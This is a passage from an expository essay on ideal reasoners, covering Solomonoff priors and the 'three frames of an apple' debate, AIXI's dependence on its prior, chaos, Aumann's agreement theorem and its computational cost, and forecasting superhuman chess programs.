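where the sum covers every program p that makes U print a string beginning with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. (We leave out any program whose opening part already does the job.) M(x) is roughly the chance that U would print x if we fed it coin flips as its program. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 to the sum and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

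Some programs stop printing without finishing a string, so these numbers can add up to less than one, and we have to rescale them to get coherent credences.

No computer, however fast, can calculate this prior exactly, so none can simulate the agent exactly. Sterkenburg gives a short argument in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that no computable method can learn to predict every computable sequence. Given any computable method, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the method gives a probability of at most 50%. The sequence is computable because the method is, and the method never learns to predict it. We can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but in general we can't tell how close the approximation is.

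We can still work out some of its properties. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) derives that a program p that prints exactly x has posterior probability 2^(−ℓ(p))/M(x). M(x) is the same for every program, so if two programs both print x and one is k bits longer, the longer one is 2^(−k) times as probable as the other. The same is true of probabilistic theories that give the frames the same probability.

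### Testing the claim with the formula

This prior gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis, including a program that computes the predictions of general relativity to a webcam's precision. The agent was therefore already considering that program before the first frame. This makes the weak reading nearly trivial, since it is equally true of the hypothesis that the apple will turn into a teapot in the fourth frame.

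Considering general relativity as a hypothesis is less trivial for a superintelligence that somebody could build, because it can't go through every program and would have to think of the theory itself. Yudkowsky argues that it would, since Riemann invented the geometry before Einstein needed it. His argument is plausible, but it depends little on what the frames show.

For the strong reading, we need k. Suppose the shortest program using general relativity is 10 bits longer than the shortest one using Newton's theory, and both predict the frames equally well. The odds are then 1,024 to 1 in favour of Newton's theory, whether there are three frames or a thousand.

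The frames can still raise the probability of both theories by eliminating some of the others, but they don't eliminate them all. If Newton's program started with a weight of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, general relativity's started with 2⁻⁶¹⁰, and the frames eliminated everything else, general relativity would rise from about 10⁻¹⁸⁴ to 0.1%, which would surely count as being under consideration. But if a program that just adds a constant to the apple's speed is 100 bits shorter than Newton's and fits equally well, general relativity is about 10³³ times less probable than that program.

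So the strong reading depends on the lengths of programs that nobody has written.

### Is general relativity simpler?

Newton's theory seemed obviously simpler to titotal. It takes fewer symbols to write down and is easier to compute, and anyone simulating a falling apple would use something simpler still. A commenter disagreed. General relativity predicts Newton's formula as a very good approximation, so data that fit the formula don't favour Newton. As for symbols, Einstein's field equations fit on one line:

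R_μν − ½Rg_μν + Λg_μν = κT_μν

The commenter suspected that people find Newton's theory simpler because they take flat space for granted and treat the mathematics of curved space as extra complexity. A mind with long practice in that mathematics might not consider it extra.

This partly persuaded titotal, who agreed that general relativity could be the simpler theory for someone who already had Einstein's evidence about light and electromagnetism. But an agent with three frames has no such evidence. The commenter said he was deliberately not defending the claim about three frames.

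Another commenter suggested that the agent should compare theories of the whole scene, including whatever makes apples and grass possible. Apples and grass need chemistry and light, and a short theory of both might include relativity, which could even make general relativity the more probable theory. It is hard to say how much weight this deserves, since the agent would first have to infer the chemistry from the pixels.

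The commenters also accused titotal of confusing simplicity with speed. They were right that the Solomonoff prior ignores running time. Two programs of the same length get the same weight even if one takes a second and the other a billion years. But the program has to print pixels, so it must contain a method of solving the equations as well as the equations. Lines of code, which titotal used, are therefore a better guide to its length than the number of symbols in a formula. The method can still be very slow and crude, which may keep it short.

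The program also needs what the commenters called bridge rules, which connect the laws of physics to what the agent sees. They have to specify a camera, a planet, an apple and so on. One commenter thought these rules would be much more complex than the laws. Another guessed that they would take a megabyte, or 8 million bits, compared with 500 bits for the physics.

If the Newtonian and relativistic programs use the same camera, planet and apple, these bits cancel and k is unaffected. They matter when the competing program contains no physics, such as one that draws a red disc and moves it down 11 pixels further each frame. A physical theory can beat this program only if it saves more bits in describing the picture than it needs to specify its camera and planet. Shadows, reflections and the shape of the apple might provide the savings, but nobody in the discussion showed that three frames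 would be enough.

### The choice of machine

All these lengths depend on the programming language. Neth gives the example of a string of ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. In a language with different basic instructions, the second program could be shorter, and an agent using that language would expect a one next. We could also design a language in which Einstein's equations are a single instruction and Newton's take a page of code.

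The usual defence is the invariance theorem. Changing the language changes the length of the shortest program for any string by at most a constant, which is roughly the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. But even a short interpreter of 1,000 bits could let the odds between two theories change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Sterkenburg points out that for a given sequence, we can make the difference as large as we like by choosing the languages afterwards.

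A universal prior gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. By a lemma used in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), it remains universal if you multiply all its weights by 1% and add the other 99% to a hypothesis of your choice. The strong reading is therefore true of only some ideal agents, since general relativity is nearly certain before the first frame under some universal priors and negligible after the third under others.

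*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives two replies to this sort of worry. The choice of machine matters only for short sequences, since the predictions of different machines converge as the data grow. It also matters less if the agent starts with our existing scientific knowledge.

The first reply concerns predictions of future bits. Newton's theory and Einstein's predict the same pixels for a falling apple, so two agents could agree about every future frame and still disagree about gravity while the camera showed only apples. The second reply changes the question, because an agent that has read our physics textbooks can learn about gravity without the apple. Neth adds that computable approximations to different Solomonoff priors don't always converge, so real machines might not agree even about future frames.

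Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory supports a preference for simplicity at all. The proof that a Solomonoff predictor eventually succeeds requires it to give every computable hypothesis some weight, but not to give simpler ones more. If he is right, even a proof that Newton's program is 10 bits shorter would give us little reason to think Newton's theory more likely to be true.

### When the prior controls what the agent does

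So far the agent has only watched. If it could act, it could get the evidence that the apple doesn't provide by pointing the camera at the sky or building a copy of Cavendish's balance. Whether it would do so also depends on its prior.

Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI has a universal prior over all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It is not computable, so its prior doesn't include itself. In sequence prediction, changing the universal Turing machine that defines the prior adds only a limited number of errors, but Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no similar guarantee.

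Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior. This is a universal prior that can be built around any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button. It puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. With one setting of their construction, the agent has 99% credence that deviating leads to permanent zero reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it expects less than 0.01 from pressing the right button. As long as it expects more than 0.01 from the left button, it keeps pressing left.

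The agent also never finds out that it is wrong, because the normal environment and the punishing one produce the same observations while it presses left. Its credence therefore stays at 99%. In one example, the agent gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but the policy it is stuck with gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half.

A suitable prior can make AIXI perform almost exactly as well or as badly as any given computable policy. If AIXI has a finite lifetime, then for any policy, some universal prior makes AIXI follow it. The languages that produce these priors can be close to ordinary ones. In the 1% example, an ordinary program needs only about seven extra bits to run on the rigged machine.

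Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural and hope that someone will define a natural one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 and failed. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, repeats the point that demanding a short interpreter on some reference machine just moves the choice to the reference machine. The damage also has limits. AIXI abandons the policy if it comes to expect almost no reward from it, it learns to predict the results of the actions it does take, and an added drive to explore would reduce the problem. Still, anyone who predicts that an ideal agent would do the decisive experiment is assuming that it has a reasonable prior.

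### Chaos

The apple's fall is easy to predict, but too many theories predict it for an agent to tell which one is correct. In other systems, an agent may know the laws perfectly and still be unable to predict what happens.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round discs. The discs have radius R = 2 cm and are L = 5 cm apart. Because the discs are curved, a small error in where we think the ball will strike one causes an error in the angle at which we expect it to leave, and the error in position grows as the ball crosses to the next disc. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R = 5.

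An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disc, so we can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next one. If a webcam locates the ball to within a millimetre, the error grows that large after two bounces. Measuring a thousand times more precisely lets us predict only about four more bounces, and quantum mechanics prevents anyone from determining the ball's position and velocity much more precisely than the atomic scale.

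A finite reasoner can therefore know, without simulating a superhuman agent, that the agent will not reliably predict the ball's position beyond about a dozen bounces, however well it thinks. With a strange enough prior, the agent might be certain of the position, but it would usually be wrong. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the weather as another example, since detailed forecasts become useless after about ten days. The paper adds that an agent may still predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often it rains in April, although in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

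Chaos limits how far ahead an agent can forecast a particular path, but how much it limits what the agent can achieve depends on whether the agent can avoid or control the chaotic part. Heninger argues that an agent can't plan to do consistently well without predictions, but he also describes how professional pinball players do consistently well. They catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable, avoiding the discs. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a reply, gives the example of a double pendulum, which moves chaotically but can be held upright by rapid vibration. It also argues that if chaos ruled out effective planning, it would rule out human planning too.

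### What the disputants could establish

The strongest result in the dispute is titotal's, and it doesn't depend on the prior. If two theories of gravity give a webcam's pixels the same probability, no reasoner, however intelligent, can use those pixels to favor one theory over the other. Anyone can check this for an apple by calculating the forces, as he did. The result would fail only if something else in the scene, such as the light, distinguished the theories, and he gave good reasons to doubt that a webcam records enough for this.

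His further conclusion, that the agent would have no reason to consider general relativity, depends on a claim about the agent's prior that he did not establish. Yudkowsky did not establish the opposite either. His argument shows that people use their data inefficiently and that a better reasoner would get more from it, but it does not show how much more the reasoner would get from three particular frames.

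One commenter suggested estimating the lengths of our main physical theories as programs and comparing them with the number of bits in a video of a falling apple that can't be compressed away. Someone could do this for a fixed programming language, with a shared camera and planet, but would get only upper bounds on the program lengths. Writing a 6,000-bit program proves that the shortest is no longer than that, but there is no general method for proving that a shorter one doesn't exist. If the shortest known Newtonian program were 5,000 bits and the shortest known relativistic one 6,000, this would be some evidence about k, at least for that language, but a cleverer programmer might reverse the order.

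Until someone tries, no one can justify a confident figure, high or low, for the agent's credence in general relativity after three frames. The question may matter less in practice than the length of the argument suggests, since titotal himself expects any real superintelligence to have far more data than three frames.

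## How two ideal Bayesians would settle a disagreement

We can't say how probable an ideal agent would find general relativity after three frames, because we don't know its prior. But if two ideal agents have the same prior, they must agree about a question of fact once each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows hers, and so on. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved this in 1976, and it holds whatever the prior is.

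People often knowingly disagree, even with people they respect. Some writers have concluded that these disagreements are suspect, and that we should move towards each other's opinions as the ideal agents seem to do. Whether this is good advice depends on how the ideal agents reach agreement and how much of that process a finite reasoner could carry out.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann's agreement theorem makes two main assumptions about the agents. They have a common prior, which means that they would have the same credences if they had the same information. Their credences are also common knowledge, which means that both agents know both credences, both know that both know them, and so on without end. Aumann proved that their credences must then be equal, even if neither agent knows what evidence the other has.

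A small game shows why common knowledge matters. Someone picks a number from 1 to 9 at random, and Alice and Bob each estimate the probability that it is either 3 or 4. Alice learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or equal to 9. Both know these rules. If the number is 1, Alice's credence is 1/3 and Bob's is 1/2.

Before either speaks, each can work out what the other thinks. Alice knows that Bob was told "1–4", and Bob knows that Alice would say 1/3 whether she was told "1–3" or "4–6". They still disagree, because Bob doesn't know that Alice knows his opinion. As far as he knows, the number could be 4, in which case she wouldn't know whether he was told "1–4" or "5–8".

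Alice and Bob now take turns announcing their credences. Alice says 1/3, Bob says 1/2, and Alice says 1/3 again. Her second announcement gives Bob new information even though her credence hasn't changed. If the number had been 4, his answer of 1/2 would have ruled out 5 and 6 for her, and she would now be certain. So Bob rules out 4 and says 1/3 as well.

Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson give a plain version of the proof in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004). Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's credence is X and Bob's is Y, and take the set of all states in which this is common knowledge. At the end of the game, this set is the numbers 1 to 3. Alice's private information divides the set into groups of states, and her credence is X in every group. If she knew only that the true state was somewhere in the set, her credence would be an average of her credences in the groups, which is also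 X. By the same reasoning, Bob's would be Y. They would then have the same information and prior, so X must equal Y.

The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that announcing credences in turn eventually leads to agreement if the number of possible states is finite.

The probability that two ideal Bayesians agree on need not be a compromise between their initial estimates. Suppose two doctors each see a positive test result for the same patient, for the disease with the 1% base rate, and each announces 15%. If they know the results come from separate tests that err independently, each can infer that the other's result was positive, and both move to 77%. If they know they read the same test strip, both stay at 15%. If one of two independent tests is positive and the other negative, the doctors start at 15% and 0.1% and agree on 1.9%, well below the midpoint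 of about 8%.

### What Alice should expect Bob to say next

Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2004) gives an example in which Alice and Bob discuss whether anyone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050. Bob says there is a 5% chance, and Alice then says 90%. If they are ideal Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, though it might be 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows. In an ordinary conversation, most of us would expect Bob to move only to perhaps 10% or 15%, out of respect for her.

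This is because Alice's credence is correct by the common prior, so somebody builds the computer in 90% of the situations in which she would reply 90% to Bob's 5%. Bob's own information divides these situations into groups. After he hears her, his estimate in each group is the share of that group in which somebody builds the computer. The average of his estimates, weighted by group size, must therefore be 90%.

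The doctors can check this with numbers. After the first doctor announces 15%, there is an 18% chance that her colleague's test result is also positive and he will say 77%, and an 82% chance that it is negative and he will say 1.9%. The average of his two possible answers, weighted by these chances, is 15%.

Cowen and Hanson state the result slightly more carefully, in terms of Alice's best public estimate of what Bob will say. Alice might expect from her private evidence that Bob will read too much or too little into her estimate. But nobody who has heard only the conversation can predict whether Bob's next estimate will be above or below Alice's last one.

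People fail this test easily. If John says that a car is six years old and Mary says three, she can usually predict that his next guess will be more than three. Cowen and Hanson report the same pattern in laboratory experiments.

### Which assumptions matter

Several of Aumann's assumptions are stronger than they need to be. According to Cowen and Hanson, it is enough for Alice and Bob to have common knowledge that her estimate is at least as high as his, even if neither knows the other's exact estimate. They also needn't be certain that the other is honest or has heard correctly, because a small chance of a misunderstanding can justify only a small difference of opinion.

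The agents can have biased minds, as long as part of each mind corrects for the bias. Cowen and Hanson compare this to a company with many irrational employees and a rational chief executive, who treats their reports as data and issues all the official statements. Two such companies would not knowingly disagree in their official statements.

Without a common prior, two ideal Bayesians can still disagree after sharing all their evidence. If two doctors see the same positive test but start from very different base rates, more discussion will not bring them to agree, because neither has information the other lacks.

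### Bayesian wannabes

Alice and Bob may also disagree because they can't do the calculations. Hanson studied such agents in *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003). A Bayesian wannabe wants the credences of an ideal Bayesian but lacks the computing power to calculate them. It can still think about what those credences would be and how much its own estimates are likely to differ from them.

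Suppose two wannabes guess the ages of cars by rules of thumb. In each possible state, a wannabe's error is the difference between its guess and the one an ideal Bayesian would make with the same information. The wannabe's average error is the average of these errors over all possible states, so it is the same whichever car they are looking at. Observing the car therefore can't help anyone work out this average, any more than it could help them work out a distant digit of π.

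Hanson assumes the two wannabes agree that their estimates meet certain easily computed consistency conditions. He proves that they can then agree to disagree about the car only if they also agree to disagree, by a similar amount, about an average error. For example, if Alice says five years and Bob says eight, she might think that his rules of thumb give answers about three years too high on average, while he thinks they don't. Private information has no bearing on this average error, so their different views of the car cannot be the root of the disagreement.

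Limited computing power is therefore a weaker excuse for disagreement than it seems, although Alice and Bob could still honestly reach different answers to a hard calculation. Aaronson points out that Hanson's result also doesn't provide a procedure for wannabes who agree about all such calculations to reach agreement about the car.

### How long the conversation takes

Aaronson looked for such a procedure. He had expected to find that honest people disagree because reaching agreement would take too much talking or computing. Alice and Bob would agree if they told each other everything they knew, but that would take too long.

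He asks only for approximate agreement. Alice and Bob have to end up with estimates within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ. With both set to 0.1, there must be at least a 90% chance that their credences differ by no more than ten percentage points. If they take turns to announce their current estimates, they need at most

1/(δε²) = 1/(0.1 × 0.1²) = 1,000 messages.

Surprisingly, the limit this formula gives doesn't depend on how much the two agents know. It is a thousand messages whether each of them has a hundred relevant facts or a billion.

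The proof tracks how much the estimates vary from state to state. Better-informed estimates vary more. A doctor without a test gives every patient a 1% chance of disease, but with a test she gives some 15% and others 0.1%. Aaronson measures this variation by squaring the estimate and averaging over all states. As long as there is a chance of at least δ that Alice and Bob are more than ε apart, each message raises this average by more than δε². The average can't exceed 1 because the estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the chance must fall below δ after at most 1/(δε²) messages.

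The thousand messages each contain an exact number, which could take many digits to write down, so Cowen and Hanson's figure of about a thousand bits is too low. Aaronson shows that two-bit messages are enough. In each message, the speaker says only whether her estimate is higher than, lower than, or close to that of an imaginary listener with no private information. The constant in that proof gives a limit of about three million messages, though he did not try to reduce it.

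The 90% chance of success is also calculated from Alice and Bob's shared prior. If that prior is badly wrong, the true state may be one that they thought very unlikely and in which they fail to agree. *Agreeing to disagree politically* adds that the limit applies only if no new evidence arrives from outside while they talk.

### Imitating the conversation

A thousand messages would be of little use if Alice needed a billion years to work out each one. To work out a message, she has to average over the possible states, and 10,000 yes-or-no facts give far too many. So Aaronson asks whether agents with limited computing power can simulate the conversation.

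He gives them two subroutines for free:

- One evaluates the quantity they are discussing in any given state of the world.
- The other draws random states from those that fit what Alice knew at the start, or from those that fit what Bob knew.

The second subroutine is a strong assumption, because Alice must be able to sample the states Bob would consider possible given any evidence he might have. Aaronson defends it by saying that we do something similar whenever we try to imagine what another person is thinking. But the drug regulator couldn't draw states that fit a rare signal, and to assume this subroutine is to assume that Alice doesn't have that problem.

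Even with both subroutines, the limited agents can't simulate the ordinary conversation. Suppose Alice sends one message if her estimate is below 50% and another if it is 50% or more. Her ideal estimate may be so close to 50%, like the regulator's posterior in a near-tie, that sampling cannot show which side it is on. An Alice who samples will then often send a different message from the one the ideal Alice would send, and Bob will draw the wrong conclusion from it.

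In Aaronson's solution, the ideal agents add random noise to their messages too. Before sending her estimate, Alice rounds it and adds a small random amount, which is more likely to be near zero than far from it. When ε is 0.1, this amount is never more than 0.25 percentage points. With the noise, a tiny error in her estimate only slightly changes the probability of each message. For example, if the noise goes up to 0.2 percentage points in either direction and her estimate is off by 0.002 points, the probabilities shift by about 1% in total. The noise raises the limit on the number of messages to 2/(δε²), which is 2,000 when δ and ε are both 0.1.

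Agreement alone doesn't show that the imitation is good enough, since two people who ignore all their evidence and always say "one third" agree immediately. To test the imitation, Aaronson imagines a referee with unlimited computing power who knows the true state of the world and has a transcript of the whole conversation. The referee has to guess whether the speakers were true Bayesians using the noisy procedure or limited agents imitating them. The simulation passes if the referee's probability of answering "true Bayesians" differs between the two cases by no more than a small limit, such as 0.00001. Aaronson proves that his simulation can meet any such limit.

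To do this, Alice builds a tree of samples before the conversation starts. She draws many states that fit what she knows. For each of these, she draws many states that Bob would consider possible, then many that she would consider possible in each of those, and so on, with one level for each message. As Bob's messages arrive, she gives more weight to the samples in which he would probably have sent them.

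The tree is enormous. With 2,000 levels and only two branches at each point, it would contain about 2^2,000 samples, and the proof requires far more branches than that. The computing time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). When ε and δ are both 0.1, this is

1/(0.1³ × 0.1⁶) = 10⁹,

so the time is exponential in about a billion. With the constants from the proof, the number of calls to the subroutines would be a number with roughly 30 billion digits. Aaronson himself gives the figure for the much looser standard where ε and δ are both one half, which is more than 2^36,864 calls.

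He argues in defence that the computing time does not grow with the number of facts Alice and Bob know, and that computer scientists often improve on the first method found for a problem. He conjectures that the exponent could fall to something like 1/(δε²). In our example the exponent would then be 1,000, which is still far too large for any computer. He also thinks that people may be able to sample states that fit what they have just heard, which would avoid most of the computation.

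Aaronson showed that an approximate simulation of two ideal Bayesians exists, but nobody could run it. A finite reasoner can still know that the two would probably come close to agreement within a thousand messages, without knowing what they would agree on.

### Agreement by keeping score

Later work avoids this computational burden by requiring less of the agents. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor and a machine learning model that see different information about each patient. They exchange predictions until the predictions are within ε of each other, and then learn what happened to the patient. They repeat this with a new patient each day.

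Collina and colleagues replace Bayesian reasoning with a condition called conversation calibration. Across all the days when the doctor says 50% in some round and the model predicts 70% in the next, the outcome must occur 70% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers, and the doctor's responses to the model must meet the same condition. Neither has to remember the whole conversation or imagine what the other might know.

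This is enough to make disagreement shrink. If the model predicts 70% and the outcome occurs on 70% of such days, its average squared error is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for the doctor's prediction of 50%. Every disagreement of more than ε therefore reduces the average squared error by more than ε², and the error cannot fall below zero. If both parties meet the condition over a long enough period, they agree within 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. When ε and δ are both 0.1, this limit is 1,000 rounds, the same as Aaronson found, and the predictions they agree on are more accurate than the ones they started with. If they only need to agree on a treatment that both consider nearly the best, the limit is 1/(δε), or 100 rounds.

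A computer can meet the condition with little computation, and Collina and colleagues show how to convert any predictive model into one that does. A hospital would have to measure whether a doctor meets it. The method depends on learning the outcomes of many similar cases, so it suits medicine much better than a single question about quantum computers in 2050. The agreed prediction is only guaranteed to improve on the two initial ones, so it may be far from what an ideal Bayesian with both parties' information would predict.

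### Agents with different priors

The definition of an ideal Bayesian agent allows two of them to have different priors, but Hanson has argued that rational agents should share one. In *Uncommon priors require origin disputes* (2006), he considers agents who have beliefs about how they got their priors, and shows that Bayesians who agree enough about those origins must have the same prior. If Mary thinks that she could just as easily have received John's prior, and he hers, she has no good reason to trust the one she got.

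Aaronson disagrees, and asks what would determine the common prior. He doesn't think it could be our shared genes, since a prior has to cover the experiences of creatures with other genes too. A prior that favours short programs depends on the choice of programming language, as it did in the falling apple example. He accepts that some priors are irrational, but doubts that there is exactly one rational prior. He also says that for Mary, working out what she would believe with John's prior is very different from adopting it.

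This dispute is unresolved, so anyone who predicts that two ideal agents will agree has to explain why they would have a common prior. Two copies of one program might well have one, but there is much less reason to expect that a person and a machine would.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies that second pair. He drops the common prior and asks how many messages a person and an AI system need to reach approximate agreement about a task. For reasoners with unlimited computing power, his upper bound is proportional to D + 1/(δ²ε²), where D is the number of possible states. When δ and ε are both 0.1, the second term is only 10,000. But a task with a hundred yes-or-no facts has about 10^30 states, so his procedure may need far too many messages to be practical. With a common prior, a thousand would be enough. For agents with limited computing power and noisy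 messages, his procedure takes exponentially longer.

Part of Nayebi's proof shows that the two agents can, with high probability, find a common prior, whatever priors they start with. But Bayes' rule gives neither of them a reason to adopt it. The result is best read as applying to agents who already want to agree. That may describe a person and a helpful machine, but not two people arguing about politics.

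### Should people who disagree meet in the middle?

Cowen and Hanson think that most human disagreements are dishonest, in the sense that people break the standards of rationality they apply to others. They suggest that we each start with an unearned belief that we reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. We readily criticise this kind of self-flattery in others, so we can't consistently rely on it ourselves.

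Cowen and Hanson also estimate roughly that if one person in ten thousand were an honest truth-seeker without this bias, and each of the world's two billion talkative people had a hundred long conversations, about a thousand pairs of truth-seekers would have met, recognised each other and stopped having such disagreements. They know of no such pairs, apart from some in cults or fan-like relationships. They conclude that such truth-seekers are extremely rare or can't recognise one another, and that none of us has much reason to think we are one.

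An experiment in *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) supports part of this. Participants kept disagreeing even after they had been given enough information to reach agreement. They used information they saw directly, but gave too little weight to the same kind of information when they had to infer it from what others did. They seem to have been too sceptical of other people's decisions.

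Many people have drawn a practical rule from Aumann's theorem. The *Modesty argument* page on LessWrong, a forum about rationality, defines this rule as the claim that rational agents who knowingly disagree about a simple fact should each move towards the other's estimate until they agree. As Yudkowsky describes it, two people following the rule would go through their arguments, find that they still disagree, and each treat the other's failure to be persuaded as further evidence. He doesn't think this procedure fits Aumann's theorem.

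Ideal Bayesians have no rule telling them to agree. Each works out what the other's statement implies about the evidence, and they come to agree as a result. People who split the difference reach agreement without doing this. If two doctors with independent positive tests both say 15%, averaging leaves them at 15%, although the evidence supports 77%. The title of *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* gives a better rule. Each positive result is 18 times as likely if the patient is ill as if the patient is healthy, so the doctors can multiply the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 18 twice and get about 77%. But they still have to know that they haven't both read the same test.

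Splitting the difference can still make an estimate more accurate. Suppose that John and Mary guess the age of a car, and that their guesses are typically off by two years, for unrelated reasons. The average of the two will typically be off by only about 1.4 years. Cowen and Hanson argue similarly that a truth-seeker should want to average over many states of mind, including other people's. This argument doesn't depend on Aumann's theorem or an ideal agent, but it assumes the two people are about equally reliable. If John's guesses are typically off by six years, the average will be off by about 3.2, and Mary would do better to ignore him. One commenter on the post about likelihood ratios similarly said that a strong chess player should rarely defer to a much weaker one.

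So Mary needs to know how reliable John is compared with her, and Cowen and Hanson expect her to overrate her own reliability. They suggest looking for signs of self-deception, such as strong emotion, self-interest or an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments, and disagreeing only with people who show more of these signs than we do. But they admit that a self-deceived person could easily pick whichever signs favour her. A record of past guesses, like the doctor's and the model's, would be harder to dispute.

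## Forecasting a superhuman chess or Go player

Chess federations keep records of this kind for every serious player, and programs have long been stronger than the best human players. The ideal agents in the earlier cases were theoretical, but chess and Go programs play real games, so we can check predictions about them. A spectator usually finds it much easier to predict that a strong program will win than to predict its next move, which seems odd because the program can only win by making moves.

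### Vinge's principle

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a person with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. An author can call a character a genius, but can only give the character plans that the author can think of. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that careful science-fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because they expected superhuman minds to arrive soon and could not work out what would follow.

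Yudkowsky turned this into an argument about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, must be unable to predict some of its moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, generalizes the argument: where perfect play is out of reach, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

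The argument shows that the weaker player must mispredict some moves, but not how often. Someone who predicted 95% of Deep Blue's moves could realistically still lose because of the other 5%. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) cites evidence that a cheater who consults a program at a few well-chosen moments can gain far more than one would expect from so few moves.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents the argument as a proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions, so she would be as smart as it is, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. The proof also needs the premise that she works out the predictions herself, since someone can predict a chess program's moves by running the program on a phone, without being any better at chess. Yampolskiy rules out only precise and consistent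 prediction of specific actions, and accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

### Predicting the result

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes an imagined game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't a strong enough player to tell them apart by their moves. To predict either man's next move, he could only name the one that looked best to him, so he would give the same answer for both. His belief that Kasparov is better changes only his forecast of the final position, which he expects to be a win for Kasparov.

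He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. To do so, he has to know that the friend wants to get him there, plans well enough to do it, and knows the city. Similarly, forecasting that a chess program will win requires knowing that it selects moves for their chance of winning, searches well, and can handle the kinds of positions that will come up.

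An outcome can be easier to predict than the actions that bring it about, even in a very simple system. One commenter, who saw nothing remarkable in this, gave the example of a thermostat. If we set it to 20°C, we can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather. Anyone who knew the weather could also predict the heating, whereas a chess spectator already sees the whole board and knows all the rules but can't calculate well enough to predict the moves.

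The Elo rating system tells her how confident she can be about the result. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, 400 points gives 0.91, and 800 points gives 0.99. The top human rating in January 2020 was 2872, a figure that appears in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), which uses the program Stockfish 8 as a benchmark because it is stronger than any human. A program 800 points above that player could expect 99 points from 100 games, for example from 98 wins and two draws.

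This confidence comes from the size of the gap. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by only 3.5 to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a set of slides on the history of computer chess. By the formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 58 points, so nobody could have justified 99% confidence in Deep Blue before the match. The slides also describe how the chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him by 1978, and won the bet with a 4.5 to 1.5 victory. The programs of the 1970s were built to win too, so knowing a program's goal is not enough to predict that it will succeed.

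### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital uses the term Vingean uncertainty for being unsure of an agent's next action but confident of the outcome. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using your probabilities, so if you give a knight move 30%, it plays that move 30% of the time. You therefore have the same expectations about either program's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and would have a good chance against RandomBlue.

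Suppose a program in a winning position has to make ten moves, and each time it has two options, one that keeps the win and one that throws it away. You can't tell which is which, so you give each option a 50% probability. RandomBlue, which picks at random, has one chance in 1,024 of choosing correctly all ten times. Deep Blue has beaten everyone you know from positions like this, so you are 99% sure it will do so.

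There is nothing wrong with your 50% figures as forecasts of single moves. If you list the two options in random order, Deep Blue will choose the first about half the time. But your credences contradict one another. The laws of probability fix a program's chance of winning as soon as they fix the chance of every move:

P(win) = the sum, over every game the program wins, of P(first move) × P(second move, given the first) × …

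The opponent's moves enter the product in the same way. If your probability for each move takes the earlier moves into account, every factor is the same for both programs, so they have the same chance of winning.

A logically omniscient reasoner could not expect different results from Deep Blue and a RandomBlue that used her probabilities, because she would know from the rules of chess which option keeps the win. If she were 99% sure that Deep Blue would choose correctly all ten times, she would have to give the correct option at least 99% on every turn, and RandomBlue would then also have a 99% chance of making all ten choices correctly. You can expect different results only because you can't work out which games are wins, so you estimated Deep Blue's chances from its record instead of adding up the probabilities of the winning games.

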